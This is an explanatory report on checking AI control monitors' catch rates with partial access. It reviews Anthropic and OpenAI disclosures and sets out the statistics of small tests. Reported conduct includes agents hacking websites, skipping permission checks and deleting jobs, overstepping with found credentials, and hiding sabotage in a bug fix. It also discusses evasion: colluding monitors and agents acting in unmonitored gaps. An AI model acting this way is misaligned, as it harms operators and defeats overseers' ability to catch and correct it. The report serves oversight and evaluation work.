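# Spot-checking AI control monitors with partial model access

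## Monitors, catch rates and partial access

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. The companies that build the most capable models increasingly use agents for their own programming and research, including safety research. Developers run monitors to catch agents that do harmful work inside the company. These monitors are separate systems, usually AI models themselves, that read what agents have done and flag what looks suspicious. Some developers publish figures on how often their monitors succeed. Outside evaluators checking these figures rarely get the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They can still run test cases through the monitor, or through the whole system around it, and count how many are flagged.

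### A bug fix with a second change in it

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a script that crashes whenever a file name contains a space. The agent corrects the faulty line, runs the tests and reports that they pass. It also edits a second file and removes an access check that protects a store of sensitive data. If the engineer checks only the fix she asked for, the work looks good. This example is invented, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's disclosures, describes a real case in which malicious code was hidden in a legitimate bug fix.

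The full record of the run is called its trajectory. It includes the engineer's instruction, every file the agent opened, every edit and command, their results and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote before acting (its chain of thought). The edit that matters here might be one of several hundred steps.

A typical monitor consists of a model, a prompt and a threshold. The prompt sets out what to look for, the model reads some or all of the trajectory and returns a score, and a score above the threshold raises a flag. Monitors differ in what they read. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview described two that run side by side, one reading only what the agent wrote and the other also reading the agent's prompts. This difference could matter a good deal for the bug fix. Removing an access check is suspicious mainly because nobody asked for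 it, and a monitor that can't see the request has to infer the assignment from the agent's own words. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes a narrower tool, a Claude model that looks only at proposed code changes and checks, among other things, whether their actual effect matches their stated purpose.

Researchers often describe the harmful part of such a run as a side task. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a prototype test, built by the evaluation organisation METR, that measures whether monitors catch agents that pursue a side task during their assigned work. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use "monitoring" much more broadly, for any type of measurement of an AI system in use. Their *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, calls the field's common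 terminology nascent. A developer's statement that it "monitors" its agents therefore needs a follow-up question about what the monitor is and what it reads.

### Blocking and offline monitors

A blocking monitor judges an action before it runs. For example, if an agent proposes an edit that removes an access check, the monitor scores the edit and blocks it if the score is too high. An offline monitor reads the trajectory afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes an arrangement in which monitors review transcripts of completed actions, and human reviewers then examine whatever was flagged and decide what to do about it. Anthropic calls this asynchronous monitoring.

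Blocking can stop an action before it does harm, but it makes agents wait, and each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. An offline monitor can take longer and see more. For example, removing an access check may look like tidying up until the agent reads the data behind it forty steps later. By the time an offline monitor catches this, however, the harm may already have happened. Anthropic accepts that risk, arguing that many routes to catastrophe pass through actions whose consequences it could reverse, or whose impact is small compared with the value of finding out that a model misbehaves. For the bug fix, the argument works if someone restores the check before anyone exploits the gap, but fails if the data has already leaked. A catch rate for an offline monitor is therefore hard to interpret without the delay between the action and its detection, which GovAI recommends that companies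 report.

Developers combine blocking and offline monitors. Anthropic listed both offline monitoring of its coding agents and automatic monitors that block some risky actions by some of those agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a composite frontier lab that runs an offline channel alongside classifiers that block actions in the most autonomous kinds of use. IT Brief Australia reported that faster review could eventually let OpenAI's after-the-fact system check actions before they happen. An evaluator has to establish early on whether a published catch rate is for a blocking or an offline monitor, because a blocking monitor that catches 90 percent of attacks stops them, while an offline monitor with the same rate only detects them afterwards.

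### What makes a monitor "trusted"

If the agent and the monitor in the bug fix example are copies of one model, and that model has a hidden aim, the monitor might let the second edit through on purpose. Because of this risk, researchers in AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are working against their developers, use the term "trusted monitor" for a monitor whose model the developers judge unlikely to be working against them. Often this is a less capable model, on the reasoning that it would be worse at pursuing and concealing a hidden aim.

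A less capable monitor may fail to understand what the edit does. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a composite lab whose monitor is itself a model of frontier capability. A developer that makes this choice has to justify trusting the monitor on grounds other than its limitations.

Anthropic has published such an argument, covering the Claude models that it used as graders, monitors and scorers while training and evaluating Mythos Preview. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they found by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They saw no warning signs of deliberate score tampering. They also set up small honeypot scenarios, in which a misaligned model acting as monitor might overlook another instance's bad behaviour, and observed nothing concerning.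 Anthropic noted that another Claude model did most of the grading in these scenarios and that they were probably not very realistic. To check the automated evaluators it used on the earlier Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on dozens of hours of human review, and partly on the evaluator model's good behaviour in ordinary use.

This is reasonable evidence against frequent or clumsy collusion. It is much weaker evidence against a monitor that colludes only in rare, high-stakes cases, because someone reading for a few dozen hours would probably never see one. Any catch rate has the same problem. An incapable monitor will fail in tests as it fails in use, but a colluding monitor could achieve an excellent measured rate by flagging every test it recognised while letting real sabotage through. Relying on a catch rate therefore means assuming that the deployed monitor can be trusted, which the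 rate itself cannot prove.

### Recall, misses and false alarms

Nobody knows how much real sabotage a developer's traffic contains, so there is no direct way to count the share that monitors catch. Developers instead use attack trajectories, built for a test, in which an agent does something harmful that the monitor should flag. GovAI calls them synthetic attacks. Suppose a monitor reads 100 attack trajectories and flags 90, then reads 10,000 ordinary ones and flags 100. Three rates follow:

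- Recall, or the catch rate, is the share of harmful cases caught: 90/100, or 90 percent.
- The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is one minus recall: 10 percent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged: 100/10,000, or 1 percent.

Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise either rate but never reduce it. Even when the false-positive rate is only 1 percent, most flags can be wrong. If 10 real cases of sabotage were mixed in with those 10,000 ordinary trajectories, the monitor would on average flag 9 of them and 100 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

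Both rates depend on what counts as a case. A monitor may score a whole trajectory once, or it may score each exchange, in which case the trajectory counts as flagged if any exchange is flagged. If the false-positive rate is 1 percent per exchange and exchanges are treated as independent (a simplification), a harmless trajectory of 50 exchanges has a chance of 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 percent, of at least one flag. Rates per exchange and rates per trajectory are therefore not directly comparable.

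Recall also depends on the stage at which it is measured. A monitor is one part of a pipeline that runs from the agent's action to a human decision, and GovAI points out that later filters can discard transcripts that the monitor flagged. If a filter discards 18 of the 90 flagged attacks, recall is 90 percent at the monitor and 72 percent at human review, which is the share of attacks that a person sees.

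All 100 attacks in this test went to the monitor, but in live use some agent activity never does. The monitored share is the proportion of activity that reaches the monitor. If that share is 80 percent and sabotage is spread evenly over monitored and unmonitored work, the 72 percent falls to 0.8 × 72, or about 58 percent. This calculation depends on the even spread. Anthropic argued that its own coverage gaps probably act like a fixed reduction in recall, because it thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them competently. It granted that an AI with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of them. If an agent learned where the gaps were and acted only there, recall over all its sabotage would fall towards zero, while the monitor's test score would stay at 90 percent.

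### Four kinds of access

Writers on AI evaluation usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. The meaning of black-box access is fairly settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as querying a model through an external interface and observing the outputs, and calls it typical of most current third-party evaluations. Grey-box access has no agreed meaning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it covers logs, prompts and records of agents' actions, without the weights. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means limited access to a model's internals, such as its neural activations. An evaluator with agent logs but no access to the model's internals has grey-box access by the first definition but not the second. For checking monitors, it is more useful to list what the evaluator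 can access than to call the access grey-box.

With access through **a product or an API**, the evaluator sends inputs to a model and reads the replies, as any customer might. This is the usual way to test models, but it works poorly for monitors. An offline monitor sends nothing back to the person whose activity it reviews, so the evaluator cannot tell whether it flagged a trajectory. If the evaluator writes a new prompt for the same public model, the result is a different monitor with its own catch rate. This access becomes informative when the developer provides an interface to the monitor itself that accepts a trajectory and returns a score or a flag, though rate limits may keep the sample small.

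**A sandbox containing the monitor.** The developer sets up an isolated copy of the working environment, with an agent, tools and the monitor, and the evaluator runs whole tasks inside it. The bug fix could run from the first instruction to the flag. However, the copy may not match the original. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outsiders may find it hard to verify the match and that internal systems change continuously. For example, Anthropic expanded its offline monitoring in the summer of 2026 to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, so a sandbox built to the earlier coverage rules would have gone out of date.

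**Supplied records.** The developer hands over logs, flagged trajectories, incident reports or its own test results. These records can contain real activity, which neither an API nor a sandbox offers, and can reveal weaknesses in the developer's testing, such as attacks that were too easy or stages that nobody tested. However, the evaluator cannot rerun anything and sees only what the developer selected. Even a very large sample cannot include a trajectory that is missing from the sampling frame, the list of records from which the evaluator draws the sample.

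An embedded evaluator works inside the company with some of an employee's access. Charnock and colleagues describe access to a mix of infrastructure, staff and documents, which the evaluator can check against one another. METR has already red-teamed a developer's monitors with this kind of access. An embedded evaluator can read the rules that route activity to a strong monitor, a cheap one or none, and can ask the engineer who wrote them why.

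The table sets out what each arrangement normally leaves hidden. Individual agreements vary.

| | Product or API | Sandbox | Supplied records | Embedded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Usually hidden |
| Monitor prompt | Hidden | Hidden unless disclosed | Hidden unless included | Visible if in scope |
| Threshold | Hidden | Hidden unless disclosed | Hidden unless included | Visible if in scope |
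| Routing rules | Hidden | Hidden unless reproduced | Partly inferable from logs | Visible if in scope |
| Live traffic | Hidden | Hidden | Selected part visible | Visible if in scope |

Developers almost always keep the weights hidden, but an evaluator doesn't need them to measure a catch rate, which is the number of flags divided by the number of cases. Weights might help to explain why a monitor missed something, or to look for signs of collusion. A hidden threshold or routing rule is a bigger problem for the measurement, because the developer could change either one after the test, and the result would then describe a system no longer in use.

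### Four checks without the weights

The most direct check is for the evaluator to write attack trajectories and run the monitor on them. This tests whether the monitor flags harmful behaviour that someone other than the developer thought up. The evaluator needs access only to the monitor's verdicts, through an interface or in a sandbox.

Seeded sabotage tests later stages of the pipeline. With the developer's cooperation, the evaluator places a known number of harmful test cases among ordinary work and follows each one through routing, monitor, filters and human review. The aim is to find out whether a harmful act would reach a person who does something about it, and how long that would take.

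To sample the audit logs, the evaluator draws trajectories of real agent activity from the developer's records, including ones that no monitor flagged, and reads them. This shows how much of the recorded activity the monitor covered and whether it missed any harmful behaviour.

The last check is whether these results are compatible with the developer's reported catch rate. An outside result of 70 percent can be consistent with a published 90 percent, because the evaluator may have written harder attacks or counted exchanges where the developer counted trajectories. With only a few dozen cases, some of the gap could also be chance.

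## What developers report about their own monitors

GovAI's 2026 review of offline monitoring knew of only two developers that had published anything about their own systems, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's figures come from its risk reports of February, April and August 2026 and from an engineering article about its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI described its system in March 2026. An outsider checking any of these figures needs to know how many cases the monitor read, how many it flagged, who produced the cases, and at which stage of the pipeline the developer counted them. Several of the published rates lack at least one of these details.

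### Which traffic Anthropic's monitors read

In February, Anthropic described a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 that checked its employees' use of Claude Code. For more than 90 percent of employees, it ran on at least 10 percent of the code edits and shell commands that Claude wrote. Each time it ran, it also examined the earlier actions in the trajectory, so it covered more than 10 percent of all actions. A fairly small minority had opted out, for example because they used Claude Code with user data that needed stricter privacy protection.

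By April, Anthropic was using its output-only monitor and its prompt-reading monitor. The sampling rates it gave that month match those in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, although by August the prompt-reading monitor ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the table, a scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
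|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from the most common scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

The monitored share of a run can differ from these sampling rates. If each tool call has an independent 25 percent chance of selection, the monitor has a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>) of reading at least one call in a run of ten. At a 0.2 percent sampling rate, that chance is 2 percent. The prompt for a late call usually includes the steps before it, so reading one call can cover much of the run. But if the harmful act comes in the last of the ten calls, the 25 percent sample has only a 25 percent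 chance of including it, though the prompt-reading monitor also receives whatever the output-only monitor flags.

Anthropic wrote in April that the prompt-reading monitor covered the majority of prompts from the most common scaffolds. According to the August commentary, it covered roughly half of scaffold tokens (tokens are the small chunks of text that models process). One figure is a share of prompts and the other a share of tokens, so comparing them doesn't show whether coverage rose or fell.

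According to the same commentary, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating in August occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. In April, the offline monitors covered only a minority of agents' work in sandboxes and excluded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and most evaluations, though Anthropic had separate monitors for training. The August report also describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. An agent working for this employee on a sensitive computing cluster started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion itself alerted people. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

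In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review. The offline monitors left out most evaluations, so this is better evidence of a coverage gap than of a low catch rate. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its review had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found all four known incidents again. That is a good result for incidents like these, but it doesn't show how many incidents of other kinds the search would miss.

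Mowshowitz gives 15 July 2026 as the August report's cut-off date. The sampling rates in the table therefore predate the wider offline coverage that Anthropic announced at the end of August.

### How many test attacks Anthropic's monitors flag

Anthropic tested its February monitor on four sets of attack trajectories and its April monitors on more than a dozen. The table shows the results an outsider would most want to check. The April rows are for the newer version of the prompt-reading monitor, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Where Anthropic published a percentage and a sample size, the count can be calculated from them.

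| Test cases | Who made them | Flagged | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: subtle attack scenarios | Synthetic, with tool results generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 170 of 187 (91%) | Monitor |
| February: simple attacks | UK AI Security Institute, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 of 37 | Monitor |
| February: other attacks from the same family of tests | Apollo Research scholars in the MATS training programme | 45 of 46 (98%) | Monitor |
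| February: real trajectories with harmful actions added | Edited by hand | 5 of 5 | Monitor |
| April: medium-effort attack strategies | A METR staff member | 7.5 of 10 strategies | Monitor |
| April: completed side tasks in a Linux benchmark | Mythos Preview, acting as the attacker | 64 of 69 (93%) | Monitor |
| April: real cases of reckless or insecure behaviour | Taken from internal use | 5 of 7 | Monitor |
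| April: internal red-team transcripts | People in an internal exercise | 5 of 5 | Monitor |
| April: the same five transcripts, mixed into a day's traffic | As above | 4 of 5 | After the second-stage filter |

Anthropic called the February exercise an early pilot. The exercise's only perfect score on more than a handful of cases came from attacks that Anthropic described as simple. The five hand-edited trajectories probably resemble real work most closely, because someone made them by choosing real runs with good opportunities for harm and changing what the agent did. However, nobody refined the edits against a monitor, as a determined attacker would.

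METR's staff member practised against the monitor for three weeks. The 7.5 in the table counts strategies that largely failed to get past it, so it can't be averaged with rates that count transcripts. The older version of the monitor, which gave verdicts without reasoning first, stopped 5 of the 10 strategies. Most of the practice was against that version, so the newer one might have looked better only because the attacks suited the older one. Anthropic responded that the attacks that beat only the older version were developed without practising on either. The best strategy got past both versions almost every time.

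Anthropic concluded that the monitor's true positive rate was likely high, but could be very low if a model knew certain strategies. Both can be true only if models rarely know or find such strategies. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic was less confident about this in its August risk report, where it acknowledged that models may understand their oversight better than its researchers believe. That would reduce confidence that models can't exploit the gaps.

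On the Linux benchmark, the newer monitor flagged 93 percent of attacks and the older one 70 percent. But the newer monitor also flagged 1 percent of ordinary internal traffic, compared with 0.3 percent for the older one, so part of the improvement may come from flagging more of everything. A fairer comparison would set both versions to flag the same share of ordinary traffic. The flag rates on ordinary traffic approximate false-positive rates if nearly all of that traffic was harmless. In February, Anthropic reported about 10,000 flags a week but not how many items the monitor had checked, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate.

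The newer monitor caught 5 of the 7 real cases of reckless or insecure behaviour, and the older one caught 6. A difference of one case means little. Still, these are the only cases in the table where nobody deliberately produced the harmful behaviour, and their catch rate is among the lowest.

Transcript length also affects the rate. On a hard benchmark of 20 cases, each run three times, the newer monitor's rate fell from 87 percent to 63 percent and then 32 percent as harmless material made the transcripts longer. Anthropic noted that the longest version is less like its own setup, because in use the monitor runs many times over a single transcript. Still, an evaluator who tests with short transcripts could get a much higher rate than the monitor achieves on a day-long task.

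Anthropic reported separate results for the output-only monitor. It flagged 96 to 97 percent of reasoning taken from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue hidden side tasks, but only 72 percent of a set of synthetic reasoning texts. Anthropic produced these texts by taking a model trained not to refuse requests and prompting it to adopt a misaligned persona. In some of the texts the monitor missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic wanted the monitor to catch the clearer examples of these, so it counted them as misses. A developer that counted only harmful actions would have reported a higher rate for the same monitor. Anthropic did not give the number of cases behind any of these percentages.

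In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only once it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's pre-deployment alignment audit failed to detect the model. Anthropic says its monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, but it gave no detection rate.

### From a flag to a human reader

Anthropic's monitors produce far more flags than its researchers can read. In February, a second model filtered out common false alarms and a summarisation tool condensed the rest. An AI control researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, roughly one for every 500 flags. In April, the second stage discarded 95 percent of the prompt-reading monitor's flags, and researchers reviewed about 50 trajectories a week by hand.

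This stage determines whether a person sees an attack, yet Anthropic has tested it much less than the monitors. Anthropic did not evaluate the February filter. For the April test, it mixed the five red-team transcripts in the last row of the table into one day of traffic. It did not run a similar test for flags from the output-only monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall. It also did not red-team the system end to end with adversarially generated transcripts.

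During Mythos Preview's internal deployment, the pipeline surfaced several of the model's most important dangerous actions, as well as some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. The monitor also flagged two exchanges in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs, but neither case reached a researcher. Anthropic thought the second stage had probably filtered them out because it focuses on high-risk pathways. Both incidents would count as successes in a catch rate measured at the monitor.

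Anthropic nevertheless expected its offline monitoring to produce evidence of egregious activity by agents inside the company, with exceptions such as deliberate underperformance. Part of its argument was that a model willing to attack once would probably attack more than once, giving the monitors more than one chance to catch it. If a model has many good opportunities and decides on each one independently, with the same small probability of attacking, the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37 percent, reached when the model attacks once on average. Otherwise, the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice.

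However, cases where the model never attacks account for 37 of those 63 percentage points. At that same rate, about 58 percent of the cases where it does attack involve a single attack. Anthropic added that a model is unlikely to tune its rate so precisely, which is fair, but a lower rate would make single attacks an even larger share of the cases with any attack. In single-attack cases, the monitors get only one chance, so the catch rate for a single transcript matters a great deal. An outside test can measure that catch rate, but not how often a misaligned model would choose to attack.

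### OpenAI's comparison with employee reports

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI says it uses across its standard internal deployments. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the coding agents' tool use and internal reasoning. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with internal security and compliance rules, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports a volume of tens of millions of interactions. It also calls the system "real-time", but IT Brief UK reports that the monitor reviews sessions after they end. An evaluator would need to ask OpenAI which description is correct.

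OpenAI's main claim about effectiveness is that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. The test cases are real, but GovAI objects that the result reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, employees notice 20 blatant cases, and the monitor flags only those 20. The monitor catches every case employees noticed, but its recall across all misbehaviour is 20 percent. OpenAI's claim does rule out a monitor that overlooks what an ordinary user would notice. To learn about the other 80 cases, someone has to plant subtle misbehaviour or read transcripts that nobody flagged.

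### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code normally asks users to approve commands and file changes. Users approve 93 percent of these requests, and many stop reading them carefully. Auto mode replaces most of these approvals with a blocking monitor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this monitor a classifier. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and favours blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons in more detail and can allow the action.

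Anthropic measured both stages on the same cases:

| | Real employee tool calls blocked (n = 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (n = 52) | Synthetic data theft missed (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a credential it found. The 17 percent corresponds to 9 misses out of 52 actions. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6 percent (3 would be 5.8 percent and 4 would be 7.7 percent), but averaging over repeated runs could. An evaluator should ask whether the figure is an average, because repeated runs on the same 52 actions are less informative than the same number of runs on new actions.

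Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which is a milder form of the weakness in OpenAI's comparison. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic described the 17 percent as "the honest number" and advised against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

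The two rows show how much a later filter raises the miss rate, an effect Anthropic has barely measured for its offline pipeline. The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, roughly the share of all flags that the offline filter discarded in April. But it also raises the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on the real actions and from 1.8 to 5.7 percent on the synthetic ones. The offline filter is a different system and may do better or worse, but its test of five transcripts was much too small to rule out a similar increase in misses.

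Auto mode's rates also exclude actions that never reach the classifier. File reads and searches skip it, as do edits to files in the project directory, which users can review later through version control. If the access check removed in the bug fix example was in a project file, the edit would have skipped the classifier and would not count as a miss. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, so evaluators should not treat 83 percent as its catch rate for sabotage.

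### GovAI's five recommendations

GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot assess the overall effectiveness of either company's offline monitoring from what the companies have made public. Its complaint about Anthropic was that the company reports how often monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. The April result of 4 out of 5 is a figure of that kind, so the complaint needs a small qualification. It remains largely correct, given how few transcripts Anthropic used and that it has kept changing the filters. GovAI recommended that companies do five things:

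1. **Report the fraction of model outputs that monitors cover, by type of deployment.** Anthropic comes closest here, but it gives sampling rates by type of traffic without saying how much traffic each type contains. Without those volumes, nobody can combine the rates into an overall monitored share.
2. **Report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.** This is recall at human review, which a developer could measure by repeating Anthropic's April test with many more transcripts.
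3. **Report the fraction of those that reviewers escalate.** A tired reviewer with 50 trajectories to read can dismiss a real attack. Anthropic stated in both February and April that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour.
4. **Report the time between an attack and its detection.** The monitoring sections of Anthropic's February and April reports give weekly review volumes but no delays.
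5. **Make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a misaligned model might really attempt.** GovAI notes that the second and third figures are informative only if this holds.

The first four are requests for numbers that a developer could produce from its own logs and tests. The fifth is harder, because nobody has a collection of real sabotage by a capable misaligned model to compare with synthetic sabotage. One attempt at realism is Anthropic's editing of real trajectories, in which the setting is real but a person invents the attack. Another is letting Mythos Preview act as the attacker, which produces a real model's attack in an artificial setting. An outside evaluator who wants to challenge either result has to supply different attacks.

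## How much a small test can show

Anthropic tested the second stage of its pipeline with five attacks. An outside evaluator with a few weeks and a rate-limited interface might run 100. If the monitor flags 90 of them, its observed recall is 90 percent, but a second batch of 100 attacks of the same kind could easily give 86 or 94. This scatter depends mainly on the number of independent cases, and an evaluator can calculate it without knowing how the monitor works.

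### The interval around a catch rate

The usual starting point is the binomial model. It treats each attack as a flip of a weighted coin, with a chance r that the monitor flags it. In a test of n attacks, the probability of exactly k flags is

P(k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) × r<sup>k</sup> × (1 − r)<sup>n−k</sup>

The attacks can vary in difficulty. If the evaluator draws them independently from one population, r is the average recall over that population. But the model requires the results of different cases to be independent.

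An evaluator knows k and n and wants to estimate r. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which statisticians call exact because it comes directly from the binomial formula, gives a lower and an upper limit for r. For 90 flags out of 100, the lower limit is 82.4 percent, the recall at which a test would produce 90 or more flags only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper limit is 95.1 percent, the recall at which a test would produce 90 or fewer flags only 2.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence level means that, over many tests, at least 95 percent of the intervals produced by this method contain the true recall.

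A monitor that catches 90 of 100 attacks in a test could have a true miss rate of one in twenty or of more than one in six. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. Catching 360 of 400 attacks, for example, gives an interval of roughly 87 to 93 percent for the catch rate.

Several of Anthropic's published results come with case counts, so anyone can calculate their intervals:

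| Anthropic's test | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| February monitor, subtle attack scenarios | 170 of 187 | 86% to 95% |
| April monitor, side tasks in a Linux benchmark | 64 of 69 | 84% to 98% |
| Auto mode, both stages, real overeager actions | 43 of 52 | 70% to 92% |
| April monitor, real reckless or insecure behaviour | 5 of 7 | 29% to 96% |
| April second-stage filter, red-team transcripts | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |

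The interval in the last row is consistent both with a filter that discards almost none of the attacks it receives and with one that discards most of them. All five intervals were calculated for independent cases, and they would be wider if some cases shared a scenario.

Many AI evaluations use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, which gives 84 to 96 percent for 90 out of 100. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on 80,000 simulated datasets with known true rates. At 100 cases, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and it did worse on smaller samples. It also fails when a monitor catches every case, because the interval shrinks to zero width and even five catches out of five would appear to prove perfect recall.

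Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative, meaning its intervals are usually wider than necessary. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which gives 82.6 to 94.5 percent for 90 out of 100. The difference is small here, and for checking a safety claim it seems reasonable to accept a slightly wider interval to guarantee coverage.

### A test with no misses

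Surgeons had a similar problem when keyhole surgery became popular and some reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication absent from a series can still happen, and that the series only limits how common it can be.

For a monitor, the limit follows from one line of algebra. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n independent attacks is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. A high miss rate makes a perfect score unlikely. The 95 percent upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect score would occur only 5 percent of the time:

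(1 − m)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If a monitor misses nothing in n test cases, the 95 percent upper limit on its true miss rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is one-sided because an observed miss rate of zero cannot be higher than the true rate, so the whole 5 percent covers the risk that the true rate is above the limit.

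| Attacks, all caught | Upper limit on miss rate | Recall at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 37 | 7.8% | 92.2% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 99% |

A claim of "at least 95 percent recall" therefore needs 59 cases without a miss, and "at least 99 percent" needs 299. The rows for 5 and 37 correspond to Anthropic's perfect scores on five hand-edited trajectories and on 37 simple attacks. Readers can't calculate a limit from a perfect score published without the number of cases.

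An evaluator can use the formula to plan a test. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents work through different kinds of network interface, uses it to set its sample size. Supporting the claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1 percent of runs takes a few hundred runs in each condition. The plan should allow for some misses, because they quickly raise the number of cases needed. Supporting "at least 95 percent" takes 93 cases with one miss and 124 with two. For "at least 99 percent", one miss raises the requirement from 299 cases to 473.

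The limit applies only to the kind of case tested. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, applies the same rule to false alarms. Its evaluator raised none on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9 percent on the false-alarm rate. The paper explicitly rejects the conclusion that the evaluator never raises false alarms, and it offers no guarantee for types of component outside the test. Anthropic's 37 catches likewise support a catch rate of "at least 92 percent" only for simple attacks of that family, not for subtle ones.

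A limit on the miss rate per attack can also look more reassuring than it is when an agent attacks repeatedly. With a 5 percent miss rate and 20 independent attacks, the chance that at least one goes unflagged is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 percent. How much this matters depends on how much progress the agent keeps after the monitor catches one of its other attacks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. In its example, a task has four steps, and an agent fails all ten test runs at each step. Under the paper's assumptions, this record supports a limit of 1 percent on the chance of completing the whole task, at 97.5 percent confidence. The limit holds for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps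 its progress. An agent attacking a monitored system keeps its progress if, for example, it removes an access check unnoticed and nobody restores it.

### Repeated runs of one scenario

Repeated runs of one attack scenario shouldn't be counted as separate cases. They can look like separate cases because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same scenario can produce different trajectories and verdicts. Counting them separately is also tempting because rerunning a realistic scenario takes much less time than writing one.

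Suppose an evaluator writes 72 scenarios and runs each one ten times, and the monitor flags all 720 runs. If the runs are independent, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/720</sup>, or about 0.4 percent. If only the scenarios are independent, it is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/72</sup>, or about 4 percent.

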